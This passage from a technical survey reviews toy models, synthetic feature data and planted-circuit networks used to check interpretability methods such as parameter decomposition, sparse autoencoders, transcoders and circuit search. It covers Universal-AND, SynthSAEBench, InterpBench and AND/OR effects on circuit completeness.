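Two further tests support this account. For every pair of inputs with codewords of the same length, the researchers moved the first input's activations onto the neurons of the second input's codeword. The largest output was always the one for the second input, so which neurons are active determines the answer. They also replaced the trained weights with a description that has only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the outgoing weights. With the network's own codewords, the loss under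 this description was 1.13 times the trained network's loss.

The codewords themselves could be replaced too, provided they didn't overlap too much:

| Codewords used with the three-number description | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, adjusted to reduce overlap | 1.36 |
| Equal length, equal use of neurons, adjusted to reduce overlap | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own | 1.13 |

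The remaining gap comes from variation in the individual weights, which the researchers could only partly explain. They also trained a version with the original random directions in 1,000 dimensions and found the same solution, so those directions didn't cause the problem in the first model.

This is much better evidence than anyone had for the original model, and it doesn't rely on parameter decomposition. The repaired network is therefore a good candidate for a matched task. The researchers planned to test decomposition methods on it but hadn't done so when they published.

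Knowing the mechanism still doesn't fully determine the right decomposition. The incoming weights split into one column per input, as before. The outgoing weights could split by neuron, and then a positive input would need the 5 to 7 components for its codeword. They could also split by output, with one component per active input. But dropping the other components would remove the leaks, which are part of what the original network computes. Anyone using this model as a test would have to decide in advance which decomposition counts as correct.

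### Pairwise ANDs

A year before the repair, a trained network had arguably computed in superposition on a task made entirely of products. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on the Universal-AND problem, in which the network must compute the AND of every pair of binary inputs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs. In his standard set-up, exactly three inputs are active at a time, and the network has 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear read-out.

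Almost all pairs have two inactive inputs, so a network could score well by always outputting 0. Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally.

The network learned a simple pattern. Each neuron reads all 100 inputs, but its weights take only two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in an apparently random arrangement. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights on a and b. If every neuron also receives a constant of 0.05 and the third active input is ignored, the groups respond as follows:

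| a | b | Group ++ | Group +− | Group −+ | Group −− | 4 × (++ minus +− minus −+ plus −−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of a and b. The read-out combines the groups using the same signs as the four-point test, which leaves only the interaction between a and b. Other active inputs add noise, but much of it averages out because each group contains many neurons.

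Every neuron contributes to every output, even when the network has enough neurons to assign one to each pair. Earlier theoretical constructions for this problem used sparse weights, so each neuron read only a few inputs. Newgas calculates that this dense solution is more accurate when few inputs are active, and weight decay also favours spreading the computation out.

Whether this counts as an earlier case of computation in superposition depends on the definition. The network computes 4,950 nonlinear functions with 1,000 neurons, which meets the definition used here. Newgas reserved the term for networks whose inputs and outputs overlap, so he did not apply it to his network, which gives each input and output its own dimension. But the main version of the repaired model does the same, so his definition would exclude it too.

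A better reason for doubt is that when Newgas froze the incoming weights at random values and trained only the read-out, the read-out weights formed a similar pattern. Learning the incoming weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. He suggests that a linear read-out may be able to recover ANDs from any sufficiently random arrangement of sparse inputs. If so, training contributed mostly the read-out. On the repaired model's task, however, random weights did far worse than the three-number description, so learning the codewords clearly mattered there.

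Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that before Gibson's 2026 paper, computation in superposition had not arisen through training in any toy model. Universal-AND is a partial exception because its network shares neurons among functions, though this required little training of the hidden layer.

The task also shows what parameter decomposition might find in a network that computes products. The incoming weights again split into 100 columns, and each input pattern uses three of them. No single column computes an AND, because an AND arises only when two columns contribute to the same ReLU. A method that returned the 100 columns as components would describe the weights correctly, but an experimenter who expected 4,950 components, one for each pair of inputs, would count it as a failure.

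### Components that don't add up

After the compressed computation model no longer counted as a valid test, Stefan Heimersheim questioned whether the remaining successes provided much evidence about parameter decomposition. He had co-authored the original method and would later co-author the repair. He was concerned about the assumption, which he calls weight linearity, that a network's weights are a sum of components that can each carry out their own mechanism alone.

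He gave a small example where the assumption fails. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ that are 120° apart, and a layer multiplies everything by 5. Its matrix is

| 5 | 0 |
|---|---|
| **0** | **5** |

With one component per feature, 5v₁v₁ᵀ correctly turns v₁ into 5v₁, and the other two components do the same for their features. But the directions aren't perpendicular, so each component also responds to the other two features, and the three add up to a matrix with 7.5 on the diagonal instead of 5. Shrinking the components by a third would correct the sum, but each one alone would then multiply its feature by only 3.33.

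Heimersheim agreed that the original method was right to treat the whole matrix as one component in this case. But he objected that the toy models where weight linearity clearly holds are trivial, naming the model of superposition and a hand-coded network. In both, each weight belongs to exactly one component. In realistic networks, mechanisms probably share neurons, and a ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) starts responding to b when b exceeds 1 if a is 0, but when b exceeds 0 if a is 1. Removing the component that carries a would therefore change how the neuron responds to b.

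He also saw reasons for optimism, since some theoretical designs for computation in superposition do satisfy weight linearity. But he knew of no trained network that worked that way.

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-authored both decomposition methods, proposed that every intervention on a decomposition, such as deleting a component, should correspond to a change in the original weights. No change to the 2 × 2 matrix removes the response to one of the three features and leaves the other two intact, so by this principle the matrix shouldn't be split into three.

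An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues supports this point. They inserted a matrix that leaves its input unchanged into the middle of the five-feature model. Their method split the matrix into two rank-one pieces, the fewest that can add up to it, rather than five, one for each feature. The original method failed on this model.

Heimersheim replied that the principle is weaker than weight linearity. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, Bushnaq's principle requires only that some set of weights exist for each combination, such as A and B without C. Weight linearity also requires that adding the weights for C to the weights for A and B give back the original network. The principle therefore explains why the matrix should stay whole, but it doesn't show that the weights for mechanisms with shared neurons add up to the original network's weights. The repaired model could help test this,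 since it is a trained network in which each neuron serves about a dozen functions.

### Harder toy models

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, similarly criticized the standard model of superposition because, although its features overlap, each weight matters to only one circuit. They built harder toy models for L3D, a method that also looks for directions in weight space but doesn't require them to add up to the network's weights.

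L3D compares the network's output on one input with its output on another, randomly chosen input. It calculates the gradient of the difference, which shows how a small change in each weight would move the two outputs closer together or further apart. It then looks for a set of directions, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one input.

| Task | Network | Error in reconstructing the gradients |
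|---|---|---|
| Copy each input | 5 inputs, 2 hidden dimensions | 19% |
| Multiply the inputs by a fixed matrix A | 10 inputs, 5 hidden dimensions | 6.4% |
| Square each input | 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 32% |

The matrix task makes weights serve several circuits at once. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the weights leading to one output carry information about every input. L3D found a subnetwork for each input. Chrisman and colleagues then used the subnetworks to estimate the entries of A, and the estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in the true values. This is good evidence because the true values come from the task and don't depend on L3D.

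In another version, 30 inputs came in groups of five that were always active or inactive together. The researchers expected each group's subnetwork to have rank 5, and L3D found subnetworks that corresponded to the groups. But subnetworks of rank 1 reconstructed the gradients almost as well, so this test didn't confirm the expected rank.

The squaring task has a more complicated relationship between weights and outputs. When the researchers set L3D to find five subnetworks, it found one for each function. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the matching output, even over fairly large distances. The researchers attribute much of the 32% error to a setting that allowed less than one subnetwork per input on average.

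The researchers had expected five subnetworks because the task has five functions, but no independent analysis of the network confirmed that number. The network also had ten neurons in each layer, so it may not have needed to share neurons between functions. In the matrix and squaring tasks, every output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. These tasks test whether L3D can separate circuits that share weights, but not how it handles a rule that multiplies two inputs.

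## Synthetic features for testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders

After training a toy network, an experimenter still has to work out what it learned. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders can avoid this step by generating activations from features they choose, without a network, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 3,200 random directions.

### A sparse sum of fixed directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the sparse-sum assumption for an activation a as

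a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

The directions d have length 1 and, like the constant b, are the same for every input. Only the features' strengths c vary, and almost all of them are zero on any one input.

The assumption restricts how features combine in the activation but not how their strengths are computed. If an earlier layer computes c₃ = c₁ × c₂, the product adds one more term to the sum, so the activation still fits the assumption. A multiplicative task can therefore suit a sparse autoencoder even if it doesn't suit a method that has to split the computation itself.

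Generating data this way guarantees that one correct dictionary exists. It doesn't guarantee that no other dictionary fits the data equally well.

### Composed features

Suppose every input is a single coloured shape, either blue or red and either a square or a circle. A dictionary with four entries could store the four properties or the four combinations:

| Dictionary | Entries | Active entries for a blue square | Total strength |
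|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | blue square, blue circle, red square, red circle | 1 | 1.41 |

The last column applies when "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. The "blue square" entry points halfway between them and needs a strength of √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly. Training favours sparsity by limiting either the number of active entries or their total strength, and the combined dictionary has fewer active entries and a lower total strength.

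Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, pointed out that this incentive can also hide rare features. Suppose a dictionary has three entries for three features, and out of 100 inputs, 30 contain features 1 and 2 together, 20 contain only feature 1, 20 contain only feature 2, and one contains only feature 3. With one entry per feature, the entries are active 101 times in total. If the entries instead represent "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 with 2", they are active only 70 times, but the dictionary can't reconstruct the input with feature 3. When the sparsity penalty is strong enough, the second dictionary has the lower loss despite that error.

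A wider dictionary doesn't necessarily help, because it also has room for more combinations. Five colours and three shapes need 8 separate entries or 15 combined ones. A reply to Till described the extreme case, in which an autoencoder with unlimited entries could reconstruct everything perfectly and sparsely. It could, for example, store every possible activation as its own entry, so that only one is ever active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues cast doubt on the broader idea that autoencoders find a unique and complete list of basic features.

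Till proposed penalising entries that point in similar directions. Another reply reported a quick trial on a one-layer language model, where the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same sparsity. This suggests that the penalty does little harm to reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the resulting entries are closer to the true features.

Three weeks later, Anders and colleagues tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). They first trained a small network, Elhage and colleagues' reconstruction model with two hidden dimensions. Its four input features came in two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and every example contained one feature from each pair. The network stored the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. They then trained sparse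 autoencoders on the network's activations.

In the first dataset, the colour and the shape always had the same strength. The autoencoders mostly learned combinations of colour and shape, and only one of the five examined closely found any of the original features. In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently, and the autoencoders learned the combinations even more cleanly.

Commenters on the post objected that the autoencoders had worked correctly. When both strengths are equal, every activation lies on one of two diagonals, so the combinations are the natural description of the data. Anders had considered the result a failure because researchers want autoencoders to recover the known features. He accepted that the true features in the first dataset weren't the ones he had claimed.

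The result for the second dataset is less obvious, because most activations need two active entries in either dictionary. For strengths a and b, the separate entries have a total strength of a + b, and the combined entries have √2 times the larger of a and b. Averaged over strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 1, these totals are 1 and about 0.94, so a penalty on total strength slightly favours the combinations. Only the penalty distinguishes the two dictionaries, because this dataset varies equally in every direction. The result therefore can't come from the data's principal directions, meaning those in which it varies most, as one reply claimed.

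On examples that contain a single feature, a combined dictionary needs two active entries and √2 times the strength. By the same calculation, the separate dictionary has the lower penalty once such examples make up more than about 22% of the data. If an experimenter wants "blue" and "square" to count as the right answer, the data must include enough examples with only one of the two.

### Sixteen thousand planted features

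SynthSAEBench is a much larger test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. The most common feature is active on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. The feature directions are random, then briefly adjusted to reduce their overlap.

Feature strengths are more structured than in earlier toy data. There are 10,880 features arranged in 128 trees, where each feature has up to four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Two children of the same parent are never active together, and a child's strength is multiplied by its parent's relative strength. The generator also adds weak random correlations among features. Although these rules involve ANDs and products, every activation is still a sparse sum of fixed directions.

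Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 entries, and scored them in three ways:

- **Reconstruction:** the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.
- **Direction match:** the average similarity between the dictionary's entries and the true directions, after pairing them one to one in the best possible way.
- **Detection (F1):** how well each entry's activity matches the presence of its closest true feature. The score is 1 only if the entry is active on exactly the right inputs.

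A Matryoshka autoencoder had the best detection score, about 0.88. This type of autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from its first 128 entries alone, then from its first 512, and so on, which pushes general features into the early entries. Matryoshka autoencoders also had the best direction match, despite poor reconstruction.

For comparison, the researchers trained linear classifiers using the correct labels. These averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect those features, but the autoencoders failed to extract some of it.

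Matching-pursuit autoencoders, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but poor direction match and detection. An ordinary autoencoder calculates the strengths of all its entries at once. Matching pursuit finds the entry that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats both steps on what remains a fixed number of times.

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructed activations so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. Its reconstructions improved while those of the other autoencoders got worse, but its entries matched the true features less closely. The researchers conclude that matching pursuit exploited accidental overlaps between directions. With more overlap, more combinations of wrong entries can add up to nearly the right activation.

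The overall ranking held when the researchers varied the correlations and made the trees deeper, but not when feature strengths varied widely. In that case, a standard autoencoder with a penalty on total strength had the best direction match, and the researchers don't know why.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the imperfect scores must be due to the autoencoders and their training, because the data fit the sparse-sum assumption exactly. But a dictionary with 4,096 entries can't give each of 16,384 features its own entry, so entries that mix several features lower the squared error even if training works perfectly. They chose the narrow dictionary deliberately because dictionaries for language models are probably too narrow too, and they regard this mixing as part of the problem to solve. Their results show that the whole procedure fails under realistic conditions, but don't separate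 the effects of a narrow dictionary from those of poor training.

A dictionary with one entry per feature would help separate them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses a dictionary of this size on the benchmark. It also turns off the rule that scales a child feature's strength by its parent's, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the standard version.

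### Checking the metrics

Researchers who train autoencoders on language models can't calculate a direction match, so they rely on indirect metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses SynthSAEBench to check whether three of these metrics give better scores to better autoencoders:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a feature from only a few dictionary entries. A high score means that those few entries contain most of the relevant information.
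- **Targeted probe perturbation** trains classifiers for several related features, deletes the entries that matter most to one of them, and measures whether the others stay accurate.
- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a classifier on data where two features always occur together, deletes the entries linked to the unwanted one, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The study compared 35 trained autoencoders, five types at seven sparsity levels each. For each metric, it calculated a rank correlation with direction match. The correlation is 1 if both rank the autoencoders in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. As a negative control, the study recalculated the first two metrics on rarer features that the dictionaries were presumably too narrow to include. A metric of dictionary quality shouldn't show much correlation on these features.

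| Metric | Entries used or deleted | Correlation, features in the dictionary | Correlation, features outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations such as "A and B" | 16 | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
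| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing was the most valid of the three, but it stops distinguishing between autoencoders too early. With 16 entries, almost all the autoencoders detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted probe perturbation had no correlation with direction match at its usual setting of 10 entries. At both settings, the correlation was higher for the features that were supposed to be missing. This negative control was needed because the 0.60 in the table would look like a good result without the 0.71 beside it.

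The study also built a perfect autoencoder from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. At the usual setting, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on spurious correlation removal. When 500 dictionary entries were deleted, better autoencoders tended to score worse, possibly because a perfect autoencoder has only one entry for the unwanted feature and the other 499 deleted entries are unrelated to it.

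The choice of synthetic data matters even for this kind of check. Across variants of the benchmark, the correlation for the spurious correlation removal metric ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so testing only the most favourable variant would have made the metric look excellent. Synthetic features also can't test metrics that depend on language, such as those that use a language model to describe what an entry responds to.

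### When features that occur together share directions

SynthSAEBench includes correlated features, but their directions don't depend on which ones occur together, as they might in a trained network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues and replaced its independent features with words from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, apart from very common ones such as "the", appeared in a passage. The features were therefore known, and they had the same correlations as in real text.

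The network's estimate of feature i is

ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where f is a feature's value, w is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is interference. With independent features it is noise, so the network spreads the directions apart and uses the ReLU to remove what remains, as in the pentagon of five features.

Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear together and the network gives both the same direction, with a length of 1/√2. When both are present, each word's output receives ½ from itself and ½ from the other word, so the reconstruction is perfect. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas two separate directions of length 1 would need 2, so weight decay favours sharing a direction. But if "December" occurs alone, "Christmas" receives an output of ½, and the network needs the ReLU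 and a negative constant to suppress it.

Prieto and colleagues first used 12 artificial features with correlations that ran in a circle, like those of neighbouring months. The same data produced three structures, depending on the size of the hidden layer. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them in opposite pairs, as expected from the earlier toy models. With 12, each feature had its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared.

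Networks trained on the Wikipedia words behaved similarly. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, which weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually occur with. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only input, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

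These results are a problem for Till's proposed penalty on similar directions, since the true directions of related words can be similar. They also limit what SynthSAEBench can show, because an autoencoder may separate correlated features when their directions are random but fail when the network has aligned them. Prieto and colleagues suggest testing autoencoders on their word data but leave this for future work.

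A circle in the activations can also arise without correlations. Networks that learned modular addition form one even though no two numbers occur together more often than others, because the computation requires the cosine and sine of each number's angle. Keeping only the directions for these values gave 94% accuracy, while removing only those directions reduced accuracy to 3%. Two toy tasks can therefore produce circles for different reasons, and a method that describes one correctly may misdescribe the other.

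### Hierarchy in the data

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, build the structure into the data and let a network form its own representation. Percolation theory studies the clusters that form among randomly filled sites on a grid. At a critical density, cluster sizes follow a power law, with many small clusters and a few enormous ones. In high dimensions, the clusters are also tree-like, with almost no loops.

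Each filled site is a possible data point. To create a hierarchy, the researchers start with every point in its own group and join neighbouring groups two at a time, in random order. Each join creates a hidden variable shared by all the points in the new group. A point belongs to a nested series of groups, much as a golden retriever is also a dog and an animal. Every hidden variable has a random value, and a point's target is the sum of the values for all its groups, divided by the square root of the number of groups. The network has to predict the target from the point's coordinates alone.

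The target is a simple sum, but a linear function of the coordinates predicts it poorly because group membership depends on the coordinates in a complicated way. On a single cluster of 200,000 points, linear regression explained 51% of the variation in the targets and the network explained 94%. Copying the target of the nearest known point also explained 94%, so the network's accuracy isn't evidence that it used the hierarchy.

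Linear probes provide better evidence. Probes trained to predict each hidden variable from the activations had lower errors than probes trained on the raw coordinates. But Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson found no sign that successive layers built up the hierarchy step by step, and they haven't yet tested whether changing the activations along a probe's direction changes the output as it should.

They suggest testing sparse autoencoders on these networks but haven't done so. It would be worth checking the sparsity assumption first. Their theory gives an average of √(πs/2) groups per point for a cluster of s points, which is about 560 for the single-cluster data, while the network's main pathway has only 256 dimensions. If the network represented all 560 variables at once, its activations would not be a sparse sum. It may well represent only the larger groups, but someone would need to establish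 this before treating the hidden variables as the features an autoencoder should recover.

### A transcoder that matches outputs by another mechanism

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads a layer's input and predicts its output. Researchers use it as a simpler substitute for the layer, so it has to imitate the layer's computation as well as its output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a small case where a transcoder doesn't imitate the computation, though Olah presents the work as very preliminary.

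The layer computes the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah specified this layer exactly, so its mechanism is known. When most inputs were zero and the rest lay between −1 and 1, transcoders learned these neurons almost exactly.

He then made one input, p, appear repeatedly, about 5% of the time in his main example. It has a value of 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra entry that responded to p as a whole and produced all three outputs at once. It also adjusted its ordinary entries for those positions so that they were inactive on p. The reason is the same as with "blue square", since the extra entry lets the transcoder handle p with one active entry instead of three.

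One entry of this kind computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. On p, this correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the layer outputs 0.5, 1 and 1, but this entry on its own gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. With x₃ fixed at 1, the entry outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 when either is 0, so the four-point test gives 1, as it would for a logical AND. The test gives 0 for every output of the real layer, so the transcoder has added an interaction between inputs that the layer treats separately.

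Such entries appeared only when the data repeated p and the training penalised active entries. Their strength depended on the product of the repetition and the penalty, so weak repetition could still produce them if the penalty was strong. A test set with the same repeated input wouldn't expose the problem, because the transcoder's outputs on it are accurate.

Olah proposes comparing derivatives as well as outputs. At p, a small change in x₁ should affect only the first output, but with the extra entry it affects all three. Penalising the difference between the derivatives of the layer and those of the transcoder removed the extra entry, although the ordinary entries for those three positions remained slightly distorted. The full comparison would take a lot of computation in a large model, but random directions can be used to estimate it with much less.

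A transcoder could avoid this penalty by using entries that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also doubts that a transcoder should match a real network's derivatives perfectly. If the network computes in superposition, each active feature uses neurons that also serve other features, and the derivatives contain traces of those features. The absolute-value layer has two neurons for every input and doesn't share them, so it can't show how closely the derivatives should match when neurons are shared.

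## Planted circuits and rules for testing circuit search and input attribution

A method that searches for circuits needs a whole network to search, so synthetic activations alone aren't enough. Researchers choose the mechanism first and then build or train a network to use it, in order to know the correct answer in advance.

### Compiling a program into weights

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that translates programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. For example, a program might report, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr gives each intermediate result its own dimensions in the activations. It puts the marking in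 a feedforward layer, because marking treats each position separately, and the averaging in an attention head, because averaging combines positions. Tracr sets the weights without training, so the circuit is exactly the one in the program.

The resulting network is very unlike a trained one. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of its weights and activations are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. Lindner's team tried compressing the activations to make them more realistic, but the parts that were entirely zero stayed zero. A circuit-finding method could therefore do well just by discarding the zeros.

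### Training a network to follow a plan

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses gradient descent instead. The experimenter specifies the steps of the computation and which part of the network should carry out each one.

Suppose the plan for adding three numbers is to compute a + b and then add c, and one attention head is supposed to hold a + b. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace this head's activations with its activations from (10, 20, 30). If the head holds a + b, the output should be 30 + 3 = 33. If it holds b + c, the output should be 1 + 50 = 51. Without the swap, both networks answer 6, so measuring ordinary accuracy wouldn't show which sum the head holds. Training uses many swaps like this one and rewards the network for matching the plan's answer after the same swap.

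This controls only the parts in the plan. Other parts can still affect the output, as in the network for 3x + 2 described earlier. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strict term to the training loss. They swap the activations of a part outside the plan and penalise the network if its answer to the original input changes.

They used strict training to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers. 85 of them follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The Tracr-based networks have up to four attention heads per layer, often more than the circuit needs, so that a search method has unneeded heads to rule out. The team trained the 16 main networks until each passed every swap test on held-out data.

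As a check, Gupta and colleagues swapped each part's activations and counted how often the output changed. Parts outside the circuit often mattered in networks trained without the strict term, but had little effect in networks trained with it. When they set activations to zero instead, some parts outside the circuit mattered again. Strict training allows these parts to add a constant to the output, which remains after a swap but not after zeroing. The researchers say this may mean that the planted circuits aren't entirely true, though they add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

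| Approach | What the experimenter knows about the circuit | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Exact by construction | Mostly zeros, no superposition |
| Interchange intervention training | Planned parts do their jobs, but others may contribute | Weights come from gradient descent |
| Strict version | Other parts add at most a constant, as far as single swaps can show | Weights resemble those of ordinary networks, but gradients are very small |

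To test realism, the team ran a search method called ACDC on compiled, planted and ordinarily trained networks, then disabled the parts it rejected. Across search settings, the planted networks' remaining accuracy tracked that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' did. Planted networks therefore behave fairly similarly to ordinary ones under this search method, but ordinary training might not have produced the same circuits.

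### How the search methods ranked

ACDC removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared it with subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network, and edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect. They scored each method on how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest.

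Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the 16 main InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Plain EAP did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points between two inputs did not differ significantly from ACDC.

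Part of this ranking may come from how the team planted the circuits. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap test was perfect. This puts methods that depend on gradients at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary network. It also weakens the team's claim that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on large language models.

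### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs only one task and has too few features to be a good test of sparse autoencoders. In a 2024 forum post, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to make a better test by training several circuits into one network. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things.

In two of the four tasks, the network reads a string of parentheses and determines either whether they balance or whether there are more left ones than right ones. In the other two, it reads a string of letters and blanks out either immediate repeats or any letter that appeared earlier. In the combined networks, a token at the start of each example identifies the task. The circuits use separate attention heads but share feedforward layers.

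Even these tasks needed a carefully built dataset. A random string of parentheses is almost always unbalanced, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". The researchers had to fix the proportions of balanced strings and of different kinds of failure. Anders reviewed the 17 InterpBench models that were public at the time and found that some of the tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation.

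He ran out of time before he could check for polysemantic neurons or train any sparse autoencoders. He acknowledges in a footnote to the post that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, the problem could be in either the autoencoder or the planting.

Anders also suspected that strict training could miss spare parts that affect the output, because it swaps them one at a time. If two spare heads carry the same information, a later layer might be able to use whichever one is intact, so no single swap would change the output. He therefore gave each spare part a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, so that training often swapped several together. Gupta and colleagues' check of the finished networks could have missed such a pair, because it also swapped parts one at a time.

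### Removing parts and restoring them

Two heads that can stand in for each other behave like an OR, so removing just one changes nothing. With an AND, removing either part changes the output from 1 to 0, so each part seems responsible for the whole output and the two effects add up to 2. But removing both parts changes the output by 1 for both OR and AND.

An experimenter can also start with both parts off and restore one. In the table, a and b are 1 when a part is working and 0 when it isn't:

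| Output | Effect of removing one part | Effect of restoring one part | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The separate effects add up to the total only for the last rule. The discrepancy equals the result of the four-point test when measured by removal, and has the opposite sign when measured by restoration.

In a language model, turning a part off usually means giving it the activations from a slightly different text, such as the store sentence with "Alice" in place of the second "John". Most circuit searches start from a normal run and remove parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, examined what such searches miss. They built small networks in which two attention heads each output 1, and a final step turns the total s into an AND, an OR or a sum:

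- AND: ReLU(s − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − s)
- Sum: ReLU(s), with the second head's output raised to 1.5

They tried ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over connections.

| Gate | Searching by removal | Searching by restoration |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All three methods find both heads | ACDC and Edge Pruning find one head, EAP finds neither |
| OR | ACDC and Edge Pruning find one head, EAP finds neither | All three methods find both heads |
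| Sum | All three methods find both heads | All three methods find both heads |

When ACDC searches the OR network by removal, it removes one head and leaves it out permanently because the output doesn't change. Removing the other head now changes the output, so ACDC keeps that one. The search order determines which head it keeps. EAP measures both heads' effects while both are on. Their total is then 2, where the OR function is flat and its gradient is zero.

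When either of two heads can produce a behaviour (an OR), a circuit with only one of them can pass the usual test of faithfulness, which checks whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. It fails a test of completeness, which checks whether deleting the circuit from the network destroys the behaviour, because the other head can still produce it. When the behaviour needs both heads (an AND), a circuit with only one passes the completeness test but fails the faithfulness test.

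Chen and colleagues therefore proposed running both searches. They label connections that only removal finds as AND, those that only restoration finds as OR, and those that both find as sums. If one search is stricter than the other, it will miss some sums and the method will mislabel them, so the team compared circuits with equal numbers of connections.

Their scheme has no label for exclusive-or. If both parts are on, removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. If both are off, restoring either one also changes it from 0 to 1. Both searches would therefore keep both parts, and the scheme would label them a sum. Removing the two parts together would expose the mistake, because the output would return to 0.

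### Two-way searches in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using indirect object identification and two other tasks. They ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of the resulting circuits. The table gives the average reduction in this count compared with searching by removal alone, as a range across the three tasks.

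| Method | Circuits with 100 connections | Circuits with 5,000 connections |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3 to 5 | 114 to 137 |
| EAP | 0.5 to 1.1 | 15 to 16 |
| Edge Pruning | 8 to 15 | 510 to 689 |

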